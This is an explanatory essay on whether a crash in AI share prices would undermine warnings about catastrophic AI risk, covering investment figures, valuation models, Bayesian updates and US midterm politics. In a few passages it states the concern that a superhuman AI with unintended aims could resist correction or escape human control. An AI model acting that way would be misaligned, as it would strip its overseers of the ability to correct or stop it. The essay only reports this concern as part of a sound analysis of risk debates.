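# Whether an AI investment bust would discredit warnings about advanced AI

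## Three claims hidden in "AI is a bubble"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that otherwise take human thought. Most of the current excitement is about large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text. These programs can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer by themselves. The excitement began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Training and running these models takes vast numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a city.

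Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year total between $720 billion and $740 billion. Not all of this money goes to AI, but most of it goes to chips and server sites, according to a Financial Times count that Finance.ua relayed in Russian in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. After paying their running costs and investments for the quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon were together $45.2 billion short, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier.

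Investors have started to wonder when AI investment will earn a return. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day at the end of October 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but Alphabet's total revenue and earnings were below analysts' expectations, and growth in search had slowed.

So people say that AI is a bubble. The trouble with the phrase is that it can carry three separate claims:

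- AI companies are overvalued.
- AI's abilities are overstated.
- AI's dangers are overstated, so those who warn of catastrophe have either swallowed the sales pitch or helped to write it.

These three claims call for different evidence. Company earnings will eventually show whether the shares are overpriced. We can find out what AI can do by testing it and watching people use it. The dangers are harder to assess because the worst of them concern systems that nobody has built yet.

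### What each claim amounts to

An AI bubble exists when prices and spending on AI companies, chips and data centres exceed what their later earnings will justify. AI can therefore be useful, and even profitable, during a bubble. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, made this point in *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, a podcast discussion with Hendrix (2025). Cummings uses AI for his own coding and does not doubt that it brings in revenue, but he doubted that the revenue was high enough relative to spending. He expected the same four companies to spend close to $400 billion over the following year, and he put their revenue from AI products at $15 billion to $20 billion, excluding OpenAI's. Spending in 2026 is now heading for nearly twice what he expected, and cloud revenue has also grown quickly.

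The timing of earnings matters as much as their size. Cummings said someone might pay $90,000 today for a guaranteed $100,000 that arrives soon, but much less if the money arrives in fifty years. (If investors want 7% a year, the distant $100,000 is worth about $3,400 now.) Shares can therefore be overpriced because AI's earnings will be too small, or because they will be large but arrive too late. Because this definition of a bubble depends on future earnings, nobody can confirm one while it lasts. Cummings claimed only that a bubble was much more likely than not.

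A bust is a large and lasting fall in those prices and in the investment that depends on them, so a brief sell-off, even one as steep as Alphabet's in October, is not yet a bust.

Doubts about AI's abilities involve two claims that people often confuse. The overhype claim is that people exaggerate what AI can do now or will do soon, regardless of how AI stocks perform. The narrower plateau claim is that AI has stopped improving or is improving much more slowly than before. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off a round of plateau claims. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay for people who work on AI policy, Leicht mentions getting plenty of questions from policymakers about whether the model had flopped.

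The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* collected much of the evidence available in 2025 for the claim that AI is overhyped. Researchers at MIT had found that 95% of companies got no return from their generative AI pilot programmes. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add between 1.1% and 1.6% to American economic output over ten years. This evidence concerns what businesses and economies gain from AI, so it is only an indirect guide to what current models can do, and an even less direct one to what later models will do. A firm can fail to profit from a capable tool because nobody there has worked out how to use it.

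The third claim is about catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and advocates who make this risk their main concern. Their central worry is that a company could build a system that is much more capable than people and has aims its engineers did not intend. People might then be unable to correct or stop it. Engineers train a model rather than design it piece by piece, so they cannot simply inspect it to find out what it will aim at. The safety community also worries that AI will help someone design a virus or carry out a devastating cyberattack.

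Members of the safety community disagree a lot about the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on machine learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reported. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offer no such percentage, but they mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as a prediction about superhuman AI made with present methods.

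The policies vary about as widely. The milder ones include legal duties to test models and report accidents, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. Stricter ones would have companies and countries slow development together, or stop it. Yudkowsky has argued for international limits on computing power, and wrote in 2023 that air strikes should destroy data centres that break those limits, as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* recounted.

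Many of the warnings come with dates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance within ten years. Such statements depend on what people in the field call timelines, which are a person's probabilities for when transformative AI, or a similar milestone, will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone with short timelines puts a high probability on its arrival within a few years. But a warning doesn't need a date. In 2023 a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a statement that gave no year and called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global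 priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Holding one claim and denying another

Paul Tudor Jones, an American hedge-fund manager, expects a crash and is also impressed by AI. In October 2025 he said the market resembled 1999, the last full year of the boom in internet shares, and was potentially far more explosive (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026 he was buying AI shares. He thought the rise had another year or two to run, followed by a "breathtaking" correction, according to IBTimes UK's *Paul Tudor Jones Warns of a 'Breathtaking' Market Crash*. In the same interview, he described the productivity revolution from AI as still in its middle stage and compared the moment to 1995, when Windows 95 came out and the internet went commercial, according to 段's *避險基金大佬：AI牛市還有1至2年可走*. In October 2026 he put the odds at 60–40 that markets were heading for a breaking point, with AI companies and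 governments competing to borrow, according to Asianet Newsable's *Paul Tudor Jones Sees AI Spending, Debt Pushing Markets To Breaking Point*.

Someone can coherently believe both that AI will change the world and that it is a bubble. Investors in 1999 were right that the internet would change the world but wrong about how soon it would make money, and the Nasdaq Composite index lost about 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

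Software and the internet are a smaller change than the industrial revolution, so Jones's comparison stops short of transformative AI in the strict sense. Leicht goes further and expects AI to change the world soon, but he also thinks a bubble has formed on top of this real phenomenon. His reason is that investors can't bet directly on AI being important. They can only buy things that roughly track its importance, such as chips, data centres and particular companies, and many of those bets can't pay off together. If the companies that make the models capture most of the revenue, the firms that sell products built on those models will suffer, and vice versa. Investors have backed both, so some of them will lose money even if AI becomes as big as anyone hoped.

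Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and Sam Altman of OpenAI have also publicly acknowledged a bubble while staying optimistic about AI. It is unclear how much weight these admissions deserve. Leicht reads Altman's as an attempt to have a quotation ready for when investors start selling.

The price of AI shares is also a separate question from the danger of AI, and Jones is again an example. At a private conference in 2025, the organisers asked a group whether there was a 10% chance that AI would wipe out half of humanity within twenty years. Most of the group disagreed, but Jones and about half a dozen others walked to the side of the room for those who agreed, according to U.Today's *Billionaire Bitcoin Investor Paul Tudor Jones Says AI Could Wipe Out Half* (2025). He said he did so because of what he had heard Elon Musk say, so this is poor evidence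 about the danger, but his views do show that a person can expect AI shares to crash and also think AI is deadly.

Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI catastrophe, believes AI is dangerous but isn't pessimistic about markets. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air* (Shapira, 2026), he puts the chance of doom at 50% and expects AI to be the best thing that ever happened to the economy until it stops doing what people tell it. He explained this on an investing show, where he also discussed whether Anthropic might become the first company worth $100 trillion.

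Views about AI's abilities and its dangers can also differ. President Donald Trump takes the abilities to be real and the dangers to be overstated. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reports that he calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and argues that the country that wins the race to build it will have a major advantage, but has also said that the predictions of AI killing people "won't happen". Conversely, someone could think that companies oversell today's chatbots and still fear a system built in 2045.

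Many people hold all three claims. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, for example, Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, argues that language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true, that fears of mass unemployment and extinction are therefore speculative, and that the real threat is a financial crash. But his case for a crash does not rest on the other two claims. Many data centres depend on loans that fall due within a few years, so he thinks a crash is likely even if AI proves transformative in the long run but takes longer than markets expect.

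The claims are still related. If AI could never get much better than it is now, both today's share prices and most warnings of human extinction would be hard to defend. But the examples show that overpriced shares alone don't prove there was nothing to worry about.

### Why people join them

These claims are easy to confuse because the same companies raise the money, make the forecasts and issue many of the warnings. Anthropic did all three in the autumn of 2026. Its seven founders had left OpenAI about five years earlier to build a company that put safety first. Its public share offering raised about $81 billion, plus $26 billion privately, and it ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropics IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. It had told investors that its models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to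 humanity", as NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reported. The risk section of its filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Meanwhile, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and the company had committed roughly $518 billion to future computing capacity.

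A reader who finds the sales pitch and the warning in the same document will naturally suspect that if one is wrong, so is the other. Some critics go further and say the warnings are a form of advertising.

The forecasts overlap as well. The economists Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied 58 technology booms and identified four signs of a bubble: uncertainty about how the technology will make money, companies whose fate depends on that technology alone, inexperienced investors, and a story about the future that moves investors of all kinds in the same direction. The journalist Brian Merchant, who applied their framework to AI, thinks the story is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that could do more or less any mental work. People buy shares because AGI might be near, and the safety community is alarmed for the same reason. Leicht adds that most experts on advanced AI earned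 their standing with policymakers by being right that AI would progress faster than expected, which puts that standing at risk if policymakers come to believe a bubble has burst.

AI shares fell in November 2026 before partly recovering, so the matter is no longer just hypothetical. Would a bust discredit the warnings, either because it is evidence against them or because officials and voters would treat it as evidence regardless? And should the warnings depend on near dates, when a danger that arrives in twenty years could be as deadly as one that arrives in three?

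## What a fall in AI share prices says about AI's progress and dangers

A crash in AI share prices would show that AI isn't dangerous only if the crash showed that AI is progressing more slowly than people thought, and if slower progress made the danger small. A crash is some evidence about both progress and danger, but each of these steps weakens that evidence considerably.

### What can make the shares fall

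A share's price is what investors will pay now for a company's future profits. A simple formula, the Gordon growth model, estimates that price by dividing the yearly dividend by the difference between the return investors demand and the dividend's expected growth rate. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives an example with a $1 dividend, a demanded return of 10% and growth of 5%, which makes the share worth $20. If interest rates rise and investors demand 12%, the share falls to $14.29, a loss of 29%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company or its technology.

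The formula also implies that a share price can fall sharply even if expected growth doesn't change. Suppose investors think growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Expected growth is still 5%, but the share is worth $11.11 in one case and $100 in the other, or $55.56 on average. If investors then learn for certain that growth will be 5%, the price falls 64%, to $20, because most of the old price came from the chance of 9% growth.

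So AI shares could crash for several reasons that say little about what AI can do:

- Interest rates rise, or lenders lose patience with companies that borrow to build data centres.
- Competition destroys profits. If several companies sell equally good models, customers get most of the benefit and shareholders get very little.
- Customers adopt AI more slowly than investors hoped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft once remarked that the productivity gains from electricity took 50 years to arrive. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that everyone was investing as if AI wouldn't take that long, as *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* recounts.
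- Something goes wrong elsewhere, such as a recession or a war.

The fall in AI share prices in November 2026 had many causes, including higher interest rates, election results and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026).

A crash would be much stronger evidence about AI if it came because models had stopped improving. Companies would then have little reason to buy ever more chips to train the next model, and investors would be right to sell. Anyone who expected dangerous AI soon because of the recent pace of progress should also become less confident.

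Shares can even fall because a technology is succeeding. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2005) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only the few firms that use it, and investors can protect themselves by owning other assets. They therefore demand little extra return for the risk and pay high prices, which good news about the technology pushes higher. But once the whole economy looks likely to adopt the technology, its failure would hurt everyone, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money around. They demand a higher return, so prices fall. Prices rise and fall as they would in a bubble, even though every investor in the model behaves rationally.

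Pastor and Veronesi found the pattern they expected in American railway shares before the Civil War and again in internet shares. After share prices hit bottom in 2002, for example, American productivity growth accelerated sharply. Two episodes are weak evidence, and less rational investors could have produced similar price patterns. But the model shows that share prices can fall even when a technology succeeds.

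### Bets that can't all pay off

Leicht's argument about incompatible bets gives another reason to expect losses even if AI does well. Besides the rivalry between companies that make models and companies that build products on them, he points to data centres. A few countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, might run AI for the whole world, or every country might insist on its own computing capacity. In 2025, Leicht thought investors were paying for both futures. As it becomes clearer which one is coming, those who backed the other will sell.

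Suppose two companies compete for a market that will be worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each company's shareholders think it has an 80% chance of winning, so they value it at $80 billion, and the two together are worth $160 billion. When one wins, the total falls to $100 billion. Shareholders have together lost 37.5%, even though the market is as large as everyone expected.

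Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, found evidence of this kind of disagreement in data on more than a million patents. They counted an industry as in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points, and risen by more than half over five years. Normally, a firm's innovation lowers its competitors' share prices, because it will take some of their business. In bubbles, competitors' profits still suffered but their share prices barely moved. Meanwhile, an innovation raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. They explain this by supposing that each firm's shareholders believe their own firm will win, so they don't see a rival's invention as a threat.

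Incompatible bets alone can't explain a lasting fall in every kind of AI share, because in the made-up example the winner's shares rise from $80 billion to $100 billion. Leicht suggests that the losses could spread. AI companies rely on governments for permits, energy and large orders, so if officials lose their enthusiasm after a few bad bets, investors may abandon sound companies too. He also thinks investors might just move their money to other AI companies, in which case there would be no bust.

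### How often a crash would come anyway

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that Nvidia's shares had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year. He started from the price of options, which are contracts that let someone buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Options cost more when traders expect bigger swings in the share price, so their prices can be used to calculate the expected size of those swings, called implied volatility. Nvidia's was about 60% a year.

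A standard model reproduces his figure. It assumes that the share price is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of its change over a year follows a bell curve. With 60% volatility, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.6. Halving the price changes its logarithm by −0.693. The probability of ending the year below half price is then

P = Φ((−0.693 − m) / 0.6)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and m is the centre of the curve for Nvidia. The centre depends on the return that investors expect: m is the logarithm of one plus that return, minus 0.18 (half the square of 0.6). With an expected return of 5%, m is −0.13 and the answer is about 17%. With an expected return of 20%, m is close to zero and the answer is about 12%. Todd's 15% lies comfortably in between.

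Some of Todd's readers thought the option market implied a much lower number. One looked up an option to sell Nvidia shares at $450, about half their price at the time. Its delta, the amount the option's price moves when the share price moves by $1, was about 5%. Another reader, who had recommended delta as the best guide to the chance that an option will pay out, noticed that the option cost $13. That price would imply an average payout of $260 if the option paid out only 5% of the time. This seemed too much to him for an option that could never pay more than $450, so he concluded that traders were pricing it as insurance against something very strange.

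But for options like this one, delta is much lower than the probability that the option pays out. With a share price of $900, volatility of 55% and interest of 5%, the standard option formula, which uses the same lognormal model, gives a price of about $13.50 and a delta of 5%. The chance that the share ends the year below $450 is 14%, so the readers' numbers fit Todd's estimate. A better reason to lower the estimate slightly is that people pay extra for protection against crashes, so option prices tend to exaggerate how likely crashes are.

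Another reader asked whether options traders already knew that new technologies tend to boom and bust. Todd agreed that the price probably reflected this, although he thought markets were least reliable in big booms and busts. The traders who set Nvidia's high price in 2024 were also allowing for a good chance that it would halve. If that chance were 15% each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one such fall in five years would be about 56%. An event like that would hardly refute everything people believed about AI.

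But Todd's figure is for one company's shares, and a fall by half isn't necessarily a bust. Nvidia's shares fell by about 60% in 2022, as he noted, the same year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone who had taken the fall as a sign that AI was failing would have been badly wrong within months. In November 2026 the shares were down 48% from that year's peak, according to Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026).

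### What happened to earlier technologies

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two colleagues looked for bubbles around 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They used statistical tests to detect a rapid rise and then a fall in the shares of the companies that brought each innovation to market, and found this pattern in 37 cases (73%). The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those the public knew more about. The companies' shares still beat the market over the whole bubble, including the fall.

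If AI is a radical and very visible innovation, then a bubble is roughly what we should expect. But the study looked only at major innovations, so it doesn't show how many bubbles formed around technologies that never became important. We would need that number before we could treat a bubble as a sign that AI is important. Pastor and Veronesi warn of a similar bias, because historians know which technologies caused a revolution but investors at the time didn't. Airships, for instance, still exist but never came into widespread use.

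The most familiar comparison is the internet, which Americans kept adopting during and after the Nasdaq's collapse. According to Pew Research Center's *Internet use*, 52% of American adults used the internet in 2000, 59% in 2002, 68% in 2005 and 76% in 2010. Packel and Rainie (2001), in *More Online, Doing More*, reported healthy growth in the second half of 2000, when internet companies were already struggling. ClickZ's *Americans Increase Internet Use in 2000* reports that about 16 million American adults gained access in those six months.

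This is good evidence that people can go on adopting a technology after its shares collapse, but weaker evidence that AI would keep improving. A household could join the internet in 2001 with existing equipment and software, whereas a much better AI model may need new chips, new data centres and investors willing to pay for them.

### Why prices still carry information

The best argument for taking a crash seriously is that investors have strong reasons to find out whether AI works. They talk to customers, count chip orders and study accounts, and anyone who spots a stall early can make a fortune by selling before the others. Share prices combine what thousands of these investors have learned. Neither safety researchers nor critics who call AI overhyped usually lose money when their forecasts are wrong.

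Evidence also suggests that share prices track the value of inventions. Haddad and colleagues describe earlier research by Kogan and others, who found that the change in a company's share price just after it received a patent reflected the patent's eventual economic impact. Haddad and colleagues found that although investors overpaid for patents in bubbles, they still paid more for those that later inventors cited more often. This suggests that share prices in a bubble are not just noise, so a large and lasting fall in AI shares would be a reason to think that AI companies will earn less than investors had expected.

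Investors care about AI's abilities only to the extent that those abilities will make money for the companies they own shares in. In early 2025 AI shares fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that seemed to need surprisingly little computing power. A cheap, capable model may hurt companies that sell chips or rival models, but it hardly suggests that AI is getting worse. Leicht thinks that investors overreacted to R1 and underreacted to OpenAI's o-series, a line of models that showed how AI could get better answers by using more computing power on each question. If he is right, share prices failed to reflect one of the more important advances of the period.

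David Cahn, who invests in young companies, wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that shares were crashing because capital spending had become unsustainable, even as he saw AI's abilities jump. He said that investors in his position see such data at least six months before the wider market does. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and readers can't check most of what he says. But if he's even partly right, public share prices don't reflect some of the best information about what AI can do.

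Share prices are even weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. They could reflect the chance of smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that leads to lawsuits, but nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. An investor who expects AI to earn trillions of dollars for ten years and then kill everyone has much the same reason to buy shares today as one who expects the same ten years of earnings without the catastrophe. So even if investors were perfectly informed, we could learn very little from share prices about whether people can control superhuman AI.

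### How much to change your mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough sense of the size of the update. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that AI progress is fast, meaning that AI will keep improving about as quickly as it has in recent years. They think a crash has a 35% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 60% chance if it's slow. Now imagine 100 worlds with fast progress and 100 with slow progress. A crash happens in 35 of the fast worlds and 60 of the slow ones, so after a crash the probability of fast progress is

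35 / (35 + 60) ≈ 37%

That change is significant, but it's far from a refutation. Even if slow progress made a crash certain, the probability of fast progress after a crash would still be 26%. The same person should also become more confident in fast progress if no crash comes, because 65 fast worlds and 40 slow ones have no crash, which gives 62%. People who would treat a bust as proof that AI was hype rarely count a rising market as evidence against that view.

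We can do better if we know why the shares crashed. Suppose the crashes divide up like this:

| Cause of the crash | Fast worlds | Slow worlds | Probability of fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, debt or an outside shock | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Competition that destroys profits | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Slow adoption | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Models that seem to have stalled | 2 | 30 | 6% |
| Any of these | 35 | 60 | 37% |

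Almost all of the drop from 50% to 37% comes from the possibility that the models have stalled. Researchers can check this by testing the models, which is a much more direct guide to a stall than share prices are. If the tests show that AI is still improving quickly, we can cross out that row, leaving 33 fast worlds and 30 slow ones. The probability of fast progress is then 52%, about where it started. Other people will choose different numbers, and someone who thinks slow adoption is a strong sign of weak models could reasonably update more.

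A crash should lower the estimated chance of catastrophe by less than it lowers the estimated chance of fast progress. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years is 10% if progress is fast and 4% if it's slow. If the crash lowers the probability of fast progress from 50% to 37%, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 7% to about 6.2%. If slow progress removed the danger completely, the chance would fall from 5% to 3.7%. Someone who was worried enough to act before the crash should still be worried enough after it, unless they were only just past that point.

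A crash could also change how fast AI develops afterwards. Todd expected one to delay AI somewhat by cutting off investment, especially for start-ups without revenue. He thought a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his timelines by a couple of years but wouldn't much change his view of how many resources should go into AI safety. Leicht was similarly relaxed in 2025 because companies had already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing power.

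The big technology companies used to be able to pay for their data centres out of profits, but Croucher (2026) reported in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that by November 2026 they relied increasingly on debt. If lenders pull back, a bust could delay AI by more than Todd or Leicht expected. This would give people more time to work on safety, although one of Todd's readers worried that companies short of money might feel they couldn't afford to go slowly.

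## The argument that a bust would discredit the warnings

A bust may be weak evidence about AI's dangers, but people could still treat it as a refutation. Todd raised this worry in 2024 and Leicht developed it a year later. Todd didn't claim that the reaction would be rational, only that many people would have it. The argument has four premises:

1. People who warn about advanced AI earned their standing by predicting faster progress than others expected.
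2. Officials and the public would read a bust as proof that those people were wrong.
3. Officials and the public would not separate share prices from what AI can do.
4. The damage would spread from the people to the safety policies they support.

If all four premises are true, the safety community would lose much of its political capital in a bust, meaning the standing with officials and voters that helps a group get its proposals heard and passed. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 41%. That is probably too low, because the premises support each other. For example, an official who confuses share prices with AI's abilities is very likely to take a bust as proof against the warnings.

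### Standing that came from being early

Being right about fast progress won advocates a hearing, but Leicht says it also led them to avoid pessimistic remarks about AI progress in public and to keep citing the most impressive test results, the largest investment figures and the strongest signs of government support. Suppose an adviser told a senator in 2025 that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment showed how important AI was. After a bust, that adviser can't easily tell the same senator that investment was never a good measure. Leicht points out that officials keep memos and meeting notes and will compare the new claim with the old one.

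But a correct forecast stays correct after shares fall. Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would soon write useful software was right. By 2026, people also had other reasons to worry about AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Americans' concerns grew during a backlash against data centres and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks. In an NBC exit poll at the November midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Presumably very few of them had followed anyone's record of predicting AI progress.

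Leicht was writing about a small group of experts and the officials who consult them. The premise fits them well, but it explains little of the public's concern.

### Reading a bust as proof

Todd expected that people who had loudly urged caution would look foolish for a while, either as alarmists or as people who had fallen for another bubble. He also expected the issue to seem less urgent, which would make new policy harder to pass for some years. The issue could lose urgency even if advocates kept their reputations. An official who decides powerful AI is ten years further away may still respect the people who warned about it, but work on something else first.

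A missed forecast could do similar damage. Anthropic's executives had said that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could exist by late 2026 or early 2027. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, thought this was too early. In *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), he wrote that if such systems didn't arrive by the end of the year, Anthropic and others with short timelines would look "a bit silly", and added that nobody listens to the boy who cried wolf. Whether false alarms have that effect is a question for research on other kinds of warning. If a bust and a missed forecast came together, officials would have trouble telling what had gone wrong.

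The safety community's opponents would also encourage officials to read a bust this way. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light AI regulation, spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. With that much money, it could make sure every member of Congress heard the claim that the warnings had been wrong.

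However, people who lose money in a bust might blame the companies that took their money. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had at least warned his new shareholders. Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* says those shareholders will have only themselves to blame if the bubble bursts.

People could also blame the warnings for causing the bust. The Nasdaq fell more than 5% on 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won the midterms. Nam's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* attributed the fall to investors' fear that the new Congress would crack down on AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, had just posted a call for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The Blaze's *Stocks plummet amid Democrat calls to end AI, wiping out trillions* (2026) blamed the fall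 on her post. The Blaze is a right-wing outlet with an obvious interest in that explanation, and one politician's post can't plausibly account for a $2 trillion loss.

Still, its reaction suggests a way to lose standing that Todd and Leicht didn't discuss. Voters could blame advocates for wrecking the economy, even if they thought the advocates were right about the technology. Many would have a personal reason for anger because, as Nam notes, ordinary Americans own AI shares through their pensions and retirement accounts.

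### Whether people separate prices from abilities

Progress in AI is becoming harder to see. A reader who commented on Leicht's essay observed that GPT-5 disappointed many people even though its abilities were roughly in line with earlier trends. The reader expected this problem to get much worse because, once AI can do a task that takes an expert a whole day, most people will hardly notice when it can do one that takes two days. After a bust, the losses would be widely reported, while continued progress would show up mainly in technical tests.

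Advocates would also have trouble explaining the difference. Leicht imagines one telling an official that they never said the bubble wouldn't burst, only that some technical trend would continue. This could be true and still sound like an excuse. He adds that the best-known forecasts came with qualifications about dates and definitions, but that these never reached the public or most politicians.

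Some people do judge the investment separately from the technology. Jasper Jackson, Hashim's colleague at Transformer, thought at the start of 2026 that a crash was highly likely, but he also called the rate of AI progress "both impressive and terrifying". Scherer, who thinks AI is overhyped, complains that politicians of every kind accept it as a revolutionary technology. He calls those who object to its effects on children or the electric grid "critics, not skeptics". If he is right, a bust would have to overturn a belief held by officials from both parties to discredit the warnings.

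This is some evidence against the premise, but it isn't very strong. Jackson writes about AI for a living, so he has more time to think about the distinction than a member of Congress does. The politicians Scherer describes formed their view of AI during a boom, and nobody knows how many would still hold it after their constituents lost their savings.

### From the people to the policies

Leicht expected at least four consequences if policymakers came to believe that a bubble had burst:

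- **Damaged messengers.** The people who had most effectively persuaded officials to take AI seriously would lose credibility.
- **Damaged pro-AI policy.** Governments justified faster permits and other favours for AI companies by promising economic dominance and national security. Environmentalists, copyright advocates, unions and critics of big technology companies lost many of those fights, and they would say that officials had fallen for Silicon Valley's fantasies.
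- **Damaged safety policy.** Officials would have another excuse to dismiss catastrophic risk.
- **Stronger anti-AI populism.** Politicians could ignore experts' claims about AI and campaign for whichever crackdown was most popular.

A bust could weaken both sides of the argument over regulation, because companies that oppose safety rules would suffer if governments stopped doing them favours.

Whether someone shares Leicht's fear of populism also depends on what they want from policy. He thought the policy environment in 2025 was broadly reasonable and worried that populists would disrupt it. Someone who wants AI development to stop might welcome populist allies, even ones who cared mostly about electricity bills. Populism has also grown without a bust. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres in November, and dozens of Democrats won on anti-technology platforms, according to NDTV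 Profit.

Safety policy could be the most exposed to a bust because so much of its justification depends on future harms. A rule meant to stop AI from escaping human control makes sense mainly to people who expect AI to become far more capable, and they have less reason to support it if they start to doubt that progress is fast. A rule that protects children from chatbots is less exposed because it deals with harm that parents can already see.

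It also had no natural base of support on the left or the right in 2025. According to Leicht, people on the right rejected its conclusion that government should regulate AI, and people on the left rejected its premise that AI was progressing quickly toward something transformative. A bust would give the left a new reason to doubt the premise and let the right say there was nothing to regulate.

### Left and right after the midterms

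AI mattered more in the 2026 campaign than Leicht had expected. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he said he wouldn't be surprised by fairly quiet midterms, because many policymakers in both parties were still avoiding the issue until they knew what voters thought. But 56% of voters in exit polling called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

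That figure may exaggerate how much AI mattered, because people asked about a subject by name tend to say it's important. Days before the vote, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. But such rankings might be too low, because concern about AI may show up in polls as concern about jobs, inequality or the power of the very rich, as Leicht (2026) had suggested in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*.

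Several elected politicians on the left now talk as if they accept the premise of fast progress. Ansari's ban on superintelligence would be pointless if nobody could build it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would imprison people for up to 20 years for breaking its limits on AI development, according to The Blaze. In his victory speech after Georgia's Senate race, Jon Ossoff said that technology bosses were building bunkers while warning that their AI "risks human extinction".

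Other people on the left still reject the premise. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) calls the extinction warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that doubles as advertising. Bode (2026) says in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the coverage distracts from a deadlier problem, which is that American regulators no longer function.

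Many of the winning Democrats also campaigned on issues that don't depend on fast AI progress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio drew on voters' unease about data centres. Voters can dislike the noise and the electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence.

The right has become more divided over regulation. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that 50% of Republican voters and 51% of Democratic voters are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, came out in favour of state AI rules after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. In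 June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quoted an observer who saw a new executive order as a win for the "safety contingent" inside the Trump administration.

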